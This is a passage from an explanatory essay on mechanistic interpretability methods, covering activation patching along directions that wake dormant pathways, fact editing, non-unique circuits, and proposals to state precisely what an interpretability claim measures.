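The best methods matched such predictions in 66% of cases in Llama-3.1-8B and 46% in Gemma-2-2B, again at the best layer. Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma results as no better than chance and the Llama results as faint signs of success. Llama still gets 95% of these additions right, so even if ablating some components destroyed its addition, that would be poor evidence that they carry the 1. The model may not have a variable for the carried 1, or may store it in a form that these methods can't find.

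MIB also found that features from sparse autoencoders were no better than individual neurons for locating variables. DAS did best overall, which isn't surprising, because researchers train it to produce the changes the algorithm predicts.

### Patches that activate a dormant pathway

Like the patches that Liu and Chen tested, a direction found by DAS may work through a pathway that the model never normally uses. Makelov and colleagues show how this can happen in a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

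$$h = (x,\; 0,\; x), \qquad \text{output} = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

The output seems to depend on the input only through the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but can't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant because it is always 0.

Suppose the input is 1, and the researcher patches in the value from an input of 5 along the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which lies halfway between the first two units. The patch is

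$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + \big(v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h\big)\,v = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1).$$

The output is now $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, as it would be if the researcher had found where the network holds its input. But the patch took the difference between the two inputs from the first unit and wrote part of it into the second, which is never active in a normal run. If the researcher instead copies the first two units in full, the hidden values are (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1.

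Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 small on the "Mary and John" task, in an MLP block that contributes little to the task. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that patching this one direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the whole block increased it by 8% on the same scale.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They object mainly to Makelov and colleagues' test, which removes the part of a direction that the next layer ignores and checks whether the patch still works. In the small network, this test would also reject the third unit, which is clearly the right answer. Patching that unit alone changes the output from 1 to 5, but after the removal, patching brings the output only to 1.8.

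Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. Patches in the MLP blocks produced the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, although the model does the task with 91.6% accuracy. They interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. In their own study of how Alpaca solves a simple reasoning task, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was about 85%.

The objection to the test is sound, but a successful patch still doesn't establish claim 4, because the patch along $v$ works by activating a unit that is otherwise inactive. Wu and colleagues would regard a confirmed case as interesting evidence of latent structure, and that may be enough for someone who only wants to control a model. But an explanation of how the model does a task has to describe the computation it performs without intervention.

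Comparing the effect of patching a direction with the effect of patching the whole component can give a useful warning, but it doesn't settle whether the direction carries the mechanism. In the small network, patching all three units has the same effect as patching along $v$, so the comparison is uninformative there. In GPT-2, even the direction that Makelov and colleagues accepted as genuine had a larger effect than patching everything at that location. They accepted it because of further evidence, including an existing circuit that indicated where the information should be.

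#### Editing a fact doesn't show where it is stored

The same problem affects attempts to locate facts. Researchers can change a fact in a model, such as a landmark's city, with a small edit to one weight matrix. But a successful edit doesn't show that the model stored the fact there. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hase and colleagues, which found that such edits can work whether or not the fact is stored in the edited weights.

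Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation. Patching an MLP block along one direction has approximately the same effect as a small weight edit of this kind. The edit can therefore create its own pathway to the new answer, even if the model retrieves the fact somewhere else. This is more evidence that an intervention can work at a place that doesn't contain the mechanism.

### More than one explanation can pass

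Sometimes two explanations make the same prediction for every intervention. The copying network again provides an example, which Wu and colleagues describe as copying the input in two different ways. We can divide its hidden activity into three directions at right angles:

$$\text{output} = \underbrace{x}_{\text{along } (1,\,1,\,0)} \; \underbrace{-\,x}_{\text{along } (1,\,-1,\,0)} \; + \underbrace{x}_{\text{along } (0,\,0,\,1)}$$

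One explanation is that the third unit carries $x$ and the other two directions cancel out. The other is that the direction (1, 1, 0) carries $x$ and the remaining two cancel out. Swapping either proposed carrier between inputs changes the output as predicted, so both explanations have perfect IIA. Ablating either carrier reduces the output to 0, so both look necessary.

Copying the first two units in full doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. The output stays the same, as both predict, because the contributions of those two directions always cancel. The explanations describe the same function and differ only in what counts as a part. To choose between them, we need a further principle, such as a preference for individual units.

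Published circuits aren't unique either. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* found that removing 20% of the connections from two of them had little effect on how well they approximated the model. The full and reduced circuits would both do well on a test of sufficiency, even though the reduced ones lack a fifth of the connections.

Joshi and colleagues argue that there are normally several circuits that can produce the same behaviour, and several sets of features that can reconstruct the same activations about equally well. A good score therefore supports several explanations, and researchers need more varied data or stronger assumptions to narrow them down.

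### Naming the quantity

The remedy that Joshi and colleagues propose is for every interpretability claim to specify three things:

- the **estimand**, which is the exact quantity the experiment is meant to measure
- the **intervention class**, which is the set of changes to the model that the claim covers
- the **equivalence class**, which is the set of explanations that the evidence can't tell apart

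For example, a paper could replace "this head performs induction" with a narrower claim that another researcher can check, such as "on these 500 prompts, restoring this head's attention weights in the ablated model raises the average log-probability of the right token by 0.3 nats." The paper would add that the test copied only attention weights and doesn't show whether other heads could produce the same recovery.

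A claim's purpose also affects what it has to specify. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering a model may require only a group of directions that together contain a concept. Editing one piece of knowledge requires separating it from the others.

They are more pessimistic about counterfactual claims, meaning claims about what the model would have done on the same prompt under an intervention that nobody made. They consider these largely impossible to verify without controlled supervision. This seems too strong for claims about a specific activation, because a researcher can rerun the prompt and make the intervention. It is more convincing for claims about a human concept such as honesty, because changing an activation may also change things other than that concept.

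Some researchers think this degree of precision is unnecessary. In 2025, Nanda and colleagues proposed judging interpretability by its results on well-chosen practical tasks, much as Shlegeris recommends. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on such a task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on that task but fail elsewhere. They point to probes built on sparse autoencoder features, which have failed when the data changed. This is a good reason to want more than practical success before making claim 4, although practical success could reasonably be enough for someone who needs a tool for one fixed setting.

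The least evidence that each of the five claims needs is as follows:

| Claim | Least evidence needed |
|---|---|
| 1. The component affects performance | A correct ablation that lowers performance on new prompts by more than matched controls do, with a replacement value that adds little damage of its own |
| 2. The component affects the explanation score | The same ablation and controls, with the parts of the score reported separately so that a fall in accuracy can't produce the result by arithmetic |
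| 3. What the score measures helps to produce the performance | A named internal variable: restoring it in the ablated model recovers performance, or breaking it in the intact model lowers performance, and doing the same to unrelated variables has little effect |
| 4. The component carries the mechanism described | The evidence for claim 1, plus swaps that change the output as the described algorithm predicts, including cases where rival explanations predict something else; a check that the patch uses a route active in normal runs; and a statement of which rivals remain |
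| 5. Interpretability and capability go together in general | Experiments that change interpretability in many different models and find that capability changes with it, using several measures of each and controlling for scale and developer |
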